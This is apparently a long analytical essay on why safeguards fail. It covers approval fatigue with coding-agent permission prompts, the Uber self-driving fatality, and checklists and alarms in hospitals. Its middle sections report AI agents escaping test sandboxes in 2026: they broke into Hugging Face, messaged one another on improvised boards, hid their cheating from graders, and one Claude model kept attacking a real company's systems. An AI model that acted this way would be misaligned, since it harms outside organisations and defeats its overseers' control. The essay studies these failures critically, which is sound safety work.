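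Anthropic also counted the cases in which the person and the check disagreed, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If both safeguards had been used together and each had worked as it did separately, they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% overall. If their mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16. Some commands seem to be hard for both people and the check to catch, which is the weakness Sagan described in redundant safeguards.

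The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's refusal rate did not change. The studies of hospital alarms lacked this kind of evidence. Approval fatigue would produce this decline. However, Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so some of those who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start.

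The testers were working on other people's code in an environment set up for the study. They had little to lose if a command destroyed something, and some may have assumed that nothing there could do real damage. In a survey of 107 practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. The 13.6% catch rate is therefore probably too low for developers working on their own projects. But even at three times that rate, they would catch only about 41% of such commands.

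The 89% figure should also be interpreted cautiously because the commands were clearly dangerous. A command like the one that deletes old branches is dangerous only if the user did not want it, which the user is better placed to judge than any automated check. In March, Anthropic tested an earlier version of its check on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than an employee intended. The check missed about nine of them (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Some of the 52 actions were included because an employee had refused them, so a person may have stopped some of the actions that the check let through.

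### Harm in real sessions

In its August post, Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. An AI model graded each session on how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

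Unlike the controlled test, these sessions involved real projects and consequences. But they are weaker evidence about the cause because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the kind of work they gave the agent. Users of the automated check may also have run longer sessions, which would give the agent more chances to do harm and make the check look worse than it is.

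Another problem is that both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose two groups of equal size each have ten sessions with serious harm. If the safety systems flag 160 sessions in the manual group and 400 in the other, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.5%, even though the check prevented no serious harm. The post does not give the number of sessions in each mode or how often the systems flagged them, so readers cannot rule this out.

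### How far to trust the company's figures

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published the test and the session data to justify a new default that makes the product quicker to use. It says that business-plan customers who use the automated check complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). The post does not list the dangerous commands, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious they were or whether they favoured the automated check.

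Some of the results reflect poorly on the company, however. Permission prompts were the standard protection in Claude Code until August, and Anthropic has now reported that paid testers using them let through six out of seven dangerous commands. An outside firm recorded the testers' answers. Only a serious flaw in the test would reverse a difference of 800 commands to six, but the exact rates should be treated as one company's results until someone else repeats the experiment.

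### What independent researchers have found

Surveys suggest that many people approve AI agents' actions without reading about them. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, which allowed more than one answer, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In a survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

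Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote were only slightly less likely than others to often approve some type of action without close review (61% against 67%). Developers who gave their agents more freedom did not make up for it with closer review or more safeguards. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70% against 43%). Wu and colleagues considered whether heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more freely, but the difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

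Both surveys recruited volunteers and relied on self-reports, which can be badly wrong. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers believed that AI tools had sped them up, although they had taken 19% longer. People may also forget clicking through prompts, in which case the true figures are higher.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a self-funded experiment with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked and seven went beyond it, for example by reading the user's bank transactions. One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI model referred to them, including all seven that went beyond the request. A third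 group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| Group | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| Saw what the model referred | 10 | 53.9% |
| Set their own rules | 10.9 | about 40% |

People in the first group did far better than Anthropic's testers, and most of the actions they missed were mild. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would not mind. The group stopped 68% of the other actions.

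Several differences between the two experiments could explain the gap. Yan's participants saw 18 prompts in plain language, were supposed to refuse more than a third of them, and had just answered questions about similar actions. Anthropic's testers had to find one bad command among possibly dozens of routine ones, which is closer to a developer's normal work. Yan's result suggests that people can judge an agent's actions reasonably well when the prompts are few and clear, though participants still approved two in five of the actions that nobody had requested.

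Setting rules in advance did not help, mainly because people put off deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan later recruited extra people for this group alone, so comparing it with the others is slightly less reliable than a fully randomised comparison.

The independent studies therefore support Anthropic's conclusion that human approval is an unreliable safeguard. They do not confirm that it is as weak as 13.6%, and none of them tested Anthropic's check.

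### The dispute over automated approval

Anthropic introduced the automated check in March 2026 as an opt-in feature called "auto mode". On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. Most actions now go ahead without a prompt. If the check blocks an action, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps, which many people without programming experience use.

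Making auto mode the default probably makes people who had switched the prompts off safer, since some check is better than none. Auto mode also sets aside the broadest rules users had written to allow commands. People who approve commands without reading them probably benefit too, if the results of the controlled test are even roughly right. The benefit is doubtful for people who read each command. In March, Anthropic told these users that the check was "arguably a regression" and said it was meant mainly for people running without prompts. A default reaches a much wider group, which includes everyone who never thought about the question, as Vonk (2026) observes in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*.

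The company's advice has also become less cautious. When auto mode launched, Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments. The August post recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that serve real customers. Rehberger worries that companies gradually relax their oversight, and this change could be an example. However, Anthropic ran tests between the two announcements and published the results, so whether it was relaxing its oversight or learning from evidence depends largely on how good those tests were.

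One of Anthropic's arguments, made by Vorwerck (2026) in *Running auto mode in production*, is that human review of every command becomes a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run at once. A developer who has to approve hundreds of commands a day will either slow the work down or stop reading them.

Critics can reply that people may come to rely on the check as they once relied on the prompt. The advice to review high-stakes changes works only if users recognise those changes in time and switch back to manual approval. An agent can reach an important system partway through a task that looked routine at first, when the user may be doing something else. High stakes also do not guarantee attention. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.1% said they watched an agent more closely when the work was important or risky. But in Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who worked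 on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did for six of seven types of action.

An experiment on checking code gives the objection some support. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automated tests did not detect. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions. They still fixed only 28 of the 71 defects, and in 79% of the cases they missed, they were highly confident that the code met the requirements. When the tests failed and a comment pointed to the problem, people readily found it.

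This looks like automation complacency in a new setting. Every task in the experiment had automated tests, so it cannot show how many of the defects people would have found without them. The experiment also concerned finished code rather than permission for an agent to act. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first half and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. This suggests that the problem is partly curable, though practice with the tasks could account for some of the improvement.

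Yan's experiment found no sign that people were more careful when they saw fewer prompts and each was more likely to matter, a benefit that supporters of automated approval might hope for. In the group asked to approve every action, seven of 18 prompts concerned an unrequested action, and people approved 40% of those seven. In the group with the AI model, seven of ten prompts concerned an unrequested action, and people approved 46% of those seven. The difference could easily be due to chance. A session of a few minutes may be too short for fatigue to set in, so the benefit could still appear over a working day.

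The harm done when users stop paying attention depends on how much they were contributing to safety. In Anthropic's test, people caught only six commands that the check missed, so it would have made little difference if they had stopped paying attention altogether. Their attention could matter more for actions that are dangerous only because the user did not want them, which the test did not include.

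Users may also offset the extra safety by giving their agents more work. The testers let through 910 dangerous commands and the check let through 116, so auto mode would lose its advantage if the extra work led agents to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands. The reported 25% increase in pull requests is much smaller than that. But Anthropic promotes auto mode as a way to leave agents running for hours on large tasks, and the number of finished pull requests is a poor measure of how many dangerous commands an agent attempts.

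*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people should supervise agents more closely and oversee them while they run, because reviewing an agent's output misses errors and tests before release cannot cover everything it might do. People can do this without approving every step. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, Anthropic's usage data show that experienced Claude Code users approve fewer individual steps than beginners but interrupt the agent more often.

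Interrupting may be a better use of a person's attention than clicking through prompts, because the person chooses when to step in. But it only works if someone is watching, and Bainbridge's argument about automated plants also applies to a developer whose agent rarely goes wrong. The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues mostly stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen a poor approach. Only 34% gave a risky or destructive command as a reason, so frequent interruptions may be evidence that users care about the quality of the work, but not that they would notice a dangerous action.

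## Incident reports from companies building and testing AI

People who use AI agents can undermine a safeguard by approving whatever the agent proposes. The companies that build and test AI make larger decisions, such as which safeguards to run during a test and who should watch it. Data on users do not cover those decisions. The main evidence comes from reports that investigators and companies publish after a test has gone wrong. Like accident investigations, these reports leave out uneventful cases, and most come from the company whose decisions are in question.

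### The Uber test car in Tempe

An outside agency, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigated one case. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with one employee at the wheel, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

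The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software, which had no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk, never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber knew that people crossed this way, because it trained its operators to watch for them. Operators told investigators that they encountered such pedestrians routinely.

Experimental software can be expected to make mistakes like this, so safety depended on whatever else could stop the car. Uber had removed or weakened four such protections.

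| Protection | What Uber did | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking | Switched them off whenever the car drove itself | The two systems' radars could interfere, and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands |
| Hard braking by Uber's software | Delayed it for a second, and ruled it out if it could not prevent the crash | The delay allowed time for a false alarm to clear or for the operator to take over |
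| A second employee in the car | Stopped using one about five months before the crash | A new tablet made note-taking easier, and Uber could run more cars |
| Video of the operator | Rarely looked at it | None given; supervisors usually checked only after someone had reported an operator |

Most of these decisions made some sense individually, but each made the others more dangerous, as in Rasmussen's account of how accidents develop. The NTSB thought removing the second employee mattered more because Uber had already cut back the automatic protections.

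The disabled Volvo system would probably have prevented the crash or made it much less severe. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in the woman's movement. The emergency braking avoided her in 17, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 miles an hour, instead of 39. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in a good result. The system was also designed to protect pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 miles an hour, about as fast as the car was going. But when Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard car of the same model, the car either missed the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it. Investigators could not give as firm an answer about the scrubber at Bhopal or the alarm on the Deepwater Horizon.

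Uber had a real technical reason for disabling the system, but its engineers could have solved the problem. After the crash, they changed their radar's frequency and agreed with Volvo on which company's system should take priority. Both systems then ran at the same time.

That left the operator to prevent a crash. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a video. She looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency among the contributing causes.

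The operator had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. That experience would have suggested that the car could manage without her, so her behaviour can be described as complacency, though the word may seem too mild for watching a video at the wheel against her employer's rules. Uber's plan depended on an operator staying alert for a whole shift while little happened, the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge had warned against.

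Uber also had evidence that its operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators doing so, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The true number was probably higher, since supervisors seldom looked at the videos. Investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at this operator's videos, and she had received an award for her performance in late 2017. During the same period, Uber removed the second employee from its cars, who could have spotted a hazard and whose presence reminded the driver to watch the road. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department. Its head of operations, who had no experience of safety management, also served as safety manager.

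### OpenAI and the breach of Hugging Face

Uber disabled the Volvo system because it interfered with the test. Companies that test AI models for dangerous abilities have another reason to switch off safeguards, which would hide those abilities.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Agents running on these models left the isolated environment meant to contain them and, looking for the answers to the test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

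In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI explains that it had disabled some safeguards so the results would reflect the models' true capabilities. The models ran without the filters that block dangerous requests in OpenAI's products, the standard instructions for agents to stay within bounds, or the automatic review of risky actions. Staff at Chernobyl had likewise isolated a safety system to carry out a safety test.

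The reason is sound for the filters, because a test in which they block dangerous work cannot show what someone could do with the model after getting around them. The same reason does not apply to monitoring, which staff can do without changing the test's result. OpenAI already monitored some models' chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works, but it had focused more on agents that wrote code inside the company than on research tests like this one.

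With the filters off, safety depended on keeping the agents isolated and on staff responding if they got out. Staff noticed signs of trouble three times before the breach.

| Date in 2026 | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | An alert led them to agents in a cybersecurity test that were misusing an internal service | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
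| 5 July | Agents had taken control of that service | Shut it down, rebuilt it with new restrictions, and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19–20 July | A new alert, then evidence that the agents had broken into Hugging Face on 11–13 July | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

The advice of 27 June is open to criticism because staff had traced the alert to its source and still let the test continue. OpenAI does not give their reasons. Agents in this test were supposed to attack computer systems, so staff may have taken activity that would be alarming elsewhere as a sign that the test was working as intended. OpenAI also does not say how many other alerts staff dealt with in those weeks, so a reader cannot tell whether they dismissed a rare warning or one of a great many, as a nurse with a noisy monitor might.

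Stopping the test that day might not have prevented the breach. On 5 July staff found a much more serious problem and did act on it. But the tests resumed two days later, and by 8 July agents had found another way out.

A response in late May could have helped for a different reason. The model mainly responsible for the breach was trained while agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, and OpenAI believes that this training reinforced its tendency to use improvised channels. If the team that noticed the problem in May had got it fixed, the model might have had less opportunity to learn to use them.

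A team saw agents using the message board in May, and responders saw it again in June. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the board or why it mattered on 5 and 6 July. This failure of communication is closer to the unheeded memo about Davis-Besse than to normalization of deviance.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. It did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

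OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for. A day's warning would have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the test, and the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the breach, did not prevent it. OpenAI also reports that its automatic review, one of the safeguards it had left out, would have flagged most of the agents' dangerous actions. It calls the experiments behind that claim preliminary.

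### Anthropic's tests with a contractor

OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company took a day to find three incidents in which its Claude models had reached the internet and gained access to the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's data.

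Anthropic had also deliberately run the models without the filters and monitoring it uses in its products, which it says is safe only if the test is properly contained. These tests were not properly contained, because Irregular, a company that supplied and helped run some of the test environments, had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic blames this on a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic had told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access and that everything around them was a simulation.

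Anthropic does not say what each company thought the other had done. If each assumed the other had closed the connection, they made the same mistake as the two fighter pilots over northern Iraq. Neither company knew about the open connection until late July. Anthropic accepts that checking every route to the internet before the tests, or reading the records more thoroughly afterwards, could have revealed it sooner.

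The earliest incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in the records for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. As with Uber's videos of its operators, the records could not help prevent harm until someone reviewed them, and Anthropic searched them only after a competitor disclosed a breach of its own.

Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found unauthorised access in six, or about one in 23,500. The total covers runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and Anthropic does not say in how many of them a model found a working connection. The rate is therefore not an estimate of how often its models would attack a real system if they had the chance.

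Closing the internet connection would have prevented Anthropic's three incidents, but some tests and training exercises need one. In two cases in May 2026, according to OpenAI, agents that had been given internet access by design used login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. Staff had not intended the agents to use other people's accounts. A company that checks only whether a test is connected to the internet would miss this problem.

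### How far to trust the companies' accounts

The operator of the Uber car told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The NTSB could correct her account because it had independent records. The tablet's data showed that she had not been using it, and her phone records showed that she was streaming a video. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, investigated themselves, with more limited outside help.

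OpenAI engaged CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate its key findings. It also worked with METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, which were to publish their own report. Their task was to assess how the models had behaved. The advice of 27 June was a decision by staff, so outsiders depend on OpenAI to learn the reasons for it. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

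Anthropic carried out its review with Irregular, although the misunderstanding was between the two companies. When it published its findings on 30 July, Anthropic was also discussing an independent review with METR, which would have access to all the records.

The admissions in these reports are easier to believe than the reassurances. OpenAI had little to gain from revealing that its staff had seen the problem in May and let a test continue in June. But it benefits if people believe that its products' safeguards would have caught the agents, and Anthropic benefits from its suggestion that newer models may behave better. Other researchers would need to test both claims.

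Anthropic published its report within a week of finding the incidents, whereas the NTSB took 20 months to report on one car crash. Quick disclosure is useful, and here it led directly to the discovery of other incidents. But a hurried report can get the causes wrong, as INSAG's first report on Chernobyl did.

### Written commitments and safety culture

A company's written rules are also safeguards, and it can undermine them by not enforcing them. Uber required a drug test after any crash. The operator's supervisor arrived at the scene in Tempe immediately after the crash, but neither he nor any other manager asked her to take one. The NTSB found that impairment had played no part in the crash, but it took the lapse as evidence that the company's safety rules had little effect in practice.

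A company can also change its own safety rules. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles the risks of more capable models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

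Models of competition between AI developers offer some support for such a change, since a company that stops alone may fall behind less careful rivals. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. Companies feel the strongest pressure to cut corners when the race is close, and under the new policy Anthropic no longer has to stop in that situation. Unlike Uber, Anthropic changed its rule openly instead of ignoring it, so outsiders can compare the old standard with the new one. One revision doesn't establish a pattern of drift, but a researcher like Vaughan would need records of such revisions to find one.

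David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, thinks the problem goes deeper than rules. He worked at the company for three and a half years and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. After resigning, he published an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’* quotes him as calling incidents like the Hugging Face breach "typical of the industry, given the speed and flexibility with which people operate".

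Robinson mainly criticises what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he believes the company is rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. He wants AI companies to have the layers of redundancy found in nuclear power plants and busy airports. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* adds that he felt he should have stayed to press for change, but thought this nearly impossible because the company was moving so fast.

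An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. OpenAI also said it was continuing to strengthen its safety and security practices, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*.

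OpenAI's reply does not fully answer Robinson's criticism that it acts after a problem appears. The pauses did happen, but the one on 25 July, which stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible for the breach, came 12 days after the breach had ended. OpenAI's own report partly supports Robinson, because it says that the controls reflected the company's understanding of the threat at the time and that the incident showed some of them were too weak for these models.

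Robinson's job let him see closely how OpenAI prepared its launches, though perhaps not how it ran its test environments. Outsiders cannot easily check a claim about a whole company's culture. More specific evidence would help, such as how often safety staff objected to a launch or test, and how often the company then delayed it.

### Organisation and alignment

The evidence so far suggests that the incidents of 2026 were mainly organisational failures, which better supervision would address. The companies also found fault with their models' alignment, meaning how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Better training would address those problems.

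The case for blaming the organisation is strongest for Anthropic, which could have prevented all three incidents by making sure the tests were offline. Its models were also working from false information it had given them. Anthropic says the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

OpenAI's decisions also encouraged the agents' behaviour. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and its creators say that some of the tasks may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be persistent, and its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around a restriction.

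OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely the impossible tasks, the models' persistence and the messages between agents. But its report suggests that none of the three was rare in this setting. More than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved, the persistence was deliberate, and staff had seen agents exchanging messages weeks before.

It is also reasonable to blame the models, because nobody at OpenAI told the agents to look for the answers on another company's systems. OpenAI calls this misaligned behaviour. It also found that the models sometimes tried to hide their cheating from the grading software, which a badly designed test doesn't explain, though it may explain why an agent got stuck.

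Anthropic's incidents allow a rough comparison because three models were all falsely told that they were offline. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company's systems and continued its attack. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet but convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, although Anthropic says it still went further than it should have. These differences suggest that the open connection does not fully explain what happened and that the choice of model also mattered. Anthropic warns against reading too much into them, because the models faced different scenarios and this was not a controlled experiment.

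The two explanations overlap, since a company's staff also decide how to train its models. But for these incidents, the organisational failure seems more important. Companies isolate a new model during testing because they do not yet know how it will behave. The people running the test should therefore plan for bad behaviour, as Uber should have planned for mistakes by its experimental software.

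A company cannot isolate a model it sells the way it can isolate one in a test, because customers want agents to work on real systems, often with internet access. Safety then depends more on how the model behaves, and on the filters, instructions and reviews that OpenAI and Anthropic had left out of their tests.

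## Trials of measures that keep safeguards working

OpenAI and Anthropic announced new safeguards after their incidents in 2026, but people can neglect or ignore a new safeguard as they did the old one. Hospitals have better evidence on how to prevent this because they already count deaths, complications and alarms, so they can compare the figures before and after a change.

### Two studies of the surgical checklist

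The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the operating team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. The team checks, for example, that it has the right patient and that its count of sponges is complete. Modern hospitals already required most of these steps, and the checklist is there to stop teams from skipping them.

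Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tried a surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals, and deaths fell by almost half (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, 2009). Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues studied Ontario, where hospitals across the province adopted checklists within about two years, and found no significant change in deaths (*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, 2014).

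| | Eight-hospital study | Ontario study |
|---|---|---|
| Where | One to four operating rooms in each hospital, in eight countries | 101 hospitals |
| Patients before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |
| How the checklist arrived | A local leader, training, and a visit from the researchers | The province made hospitals publish how often they used it, and required no team training |

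In Ontario, the odds of death fell by about 9%, with a margin of error from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, so the checklist may have had some effect. If the fall was real, about 64 of the 106,370 patients in the second period survived because of it. But the study was large enough to rule out anything close to the halving of deaths in the eight hospitals.

The two sides debated the evidence in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019). Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande blamed the way Ontario had introduced the checklist. They also objected that the study measured results too soon and that most of its patients had outpatient operations, from which few people die.

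The Ontario data weaken these objections. Among patients who stayed in hospital, deaths fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, a change that was also not statistically significant. Ninety-seven of the hospitals had used an educational programme or other special measure to introduce the checklist, although these could range from one lecture to months of coaching.

On the other side, David Urbach and Justin Dimick argued that studies with striking results tend to select the better teams. In South Carolina, deaths did not fall statewide, but they fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a voluntary programme of training and coaching. Those hospitals may have been improving anyway. Haynes and Gawande accepted that teams with the capacity to improve are the most likely to use the checklist well, but replied that even motivated teams need a tool.

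The strongest evidence for surgical checklists comes from Scotland, where deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39% during a national safety programme that emphasised the checklist. Deaths did not fall similarly among patients who had no operation, so a general improvement in care is a less likely explanation. The comparison still cannot separate the checklist's effect from that of the rest of the programme.

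By 2019, only one published trial had introduced the checklist in random order, in two hospitals. Complications fell, but deaths did not fall significantly. Critics pointed out that the trial's analysis left out patients whose teams were supposed to use the checklist but didn't, so the results didn't count these failures of the safeguard. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found inconsistent improvement in adverse events after surgery.

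### Boxes ticked without the checks

Another explanation is that many Ontario teams recorded the checklist as completed without doing it. After June 2010, the province's hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* included remarks from an editorial published with the Ontario study and written by Dr Leape, a Harvard specialist.

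Unlike the Ontario operations, 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen in 2021 were filmed, and in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) compared the video with the electronic records. They counted an item as done if someone said it aloud at the right time. On average, the teams did 47% of the items, while the records showed 89%, or about 13 and 25 of the 28 items on that hospital's list. The teams skipped the final check in nine operations, but the records showed it missing in only about three. The eight-item check before the first cut typically took about 40 seconds.

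Staff may have checked some of the missing items silently, which the researchers could not count. But the staff had agreed to be filmed and may have been more careful than usual. Ticking an item without checking it is a bypass that does not show in the record, like scanning a copy of a patient's barcode on the doorframe.

Showing that the missing checks caused deaths is harder. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations. The odds of death fell by about three-quarters for patients whose checklists were completed, but did not fall for the others. This could mean that the checklist helps only when teams really use it. But a team whose patient is bleeding heavily has little time for a checklist, so the sickest patients may be the ones with incomplete checklists. Urbach and colleagues think this explains much of the difference.

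Hospitals can get staff to complete more of their checklists. Jain and colleagues made specific team members responsible for each item and added a memory aid, after which observers saw teams complete 77% of the items, up from 27%. ECRI (2014), an American patient-safety organisation, describes a children's hospital that raised adherence from 30% to 96% of operations over two years. The hospital had expected surgeons to run the checklist but had never specified their role. It clarified who did what and let staff adapt the list to their own work. These results measure use of the checklist, not patients' survival, so they don't settle whether checklists reduce deaths. They do suggest that managers who want staff to keep following a procedure should change the procedure as well as demand compliance.

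### Fewer false alarms

Alarm programmes aim to make each remaining alarm worth answering. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports on a programme in which intensive-care nurses attended workshops and used a manual on managing alarms. The researchers recorded alarms for 200 hours in total. The numbers of true and false alarms below are calculated from the percentages they reported.

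| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All alarms | 694 | 522 |
| False | 79.5% (about 552) | 48.9% (about 255) |
| True | 20.3% (about 141) | 50.2% (about 262) |

False alarms fell by 54%. About one alarm in five signalled a real problem before the programme, and about one in two did afterwards. However, true alarms rose by 86%, which the training does not obviously explain. The patients may have been sicker in the second period, or the nurses may have chosen settings that caught more real problems. A comparison unit without the training would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

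Other hospitals have been less successful. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) tried new default alarm settings and ordinary training in an intensive-care unit and concluded that these were not enough to reduce alarm fatigue (*Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*).

A hospital can also remove too many alarms. In *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues (2021) aimed to cut a type of blood-oxygen alarm that usually stopped by itself from 14 an hour per baby to seven. To check whether this made the babies less safe, they also tracked how long the babies' oxygen stayed within its target range. Alarm counts alone don't measure safety or how quickly nurses respond to the remaining alarms.

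### What near-miss reports can show

Aviation can learn from mistakes that don't cause accidents. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which American pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report mistakes and near misses in confidence. NASA removes names before it shares a report. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, pays for the system but does not run it, so people don't have to report their mistakes to the body that could punish them. If someone reports an accidental breach of the rules within ten days, the FAA will usually waive the penalty.

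The system followed a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots. Similarly, the memo about the valve at Davis-Besse did not reach Three Mile Island.

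Near-miss reports can reveal that a hazard exists and how people got into it, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported. Suppose flight crews make a certain mistake 1,000 times a year and report a tenth of the cases. If a safety campaign persuades them to report a fifth, the count doubles from 100 to 200, although flying is no more dangerous. A low count may mean that a hazard is rare or that people are afraid to report it.

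The reports probably also miss many cases in which someone deliberately bypassed a safeguard. The FAA's waiver covers only accidental breaches, so a mechanic who bypassed one on purpose has less reason to come forward. The system also opened to the whole country at once, so there is no comparison group to show how many crashes it has prevented.

### Designing out the reason to bypass a guard

Under ISO 14119, the international standard on interlocks, the designer addresses deliberate bypassing before the machine reaches the factory. The designer lists the tasks workers do on the machine, such as setting it up, clearing a jam and cleaning it, and checks whether they can do each one with the guard working. The designer then considers what workers would gain by defeating the guard, such as more speed, a better view or fewer interruptions.

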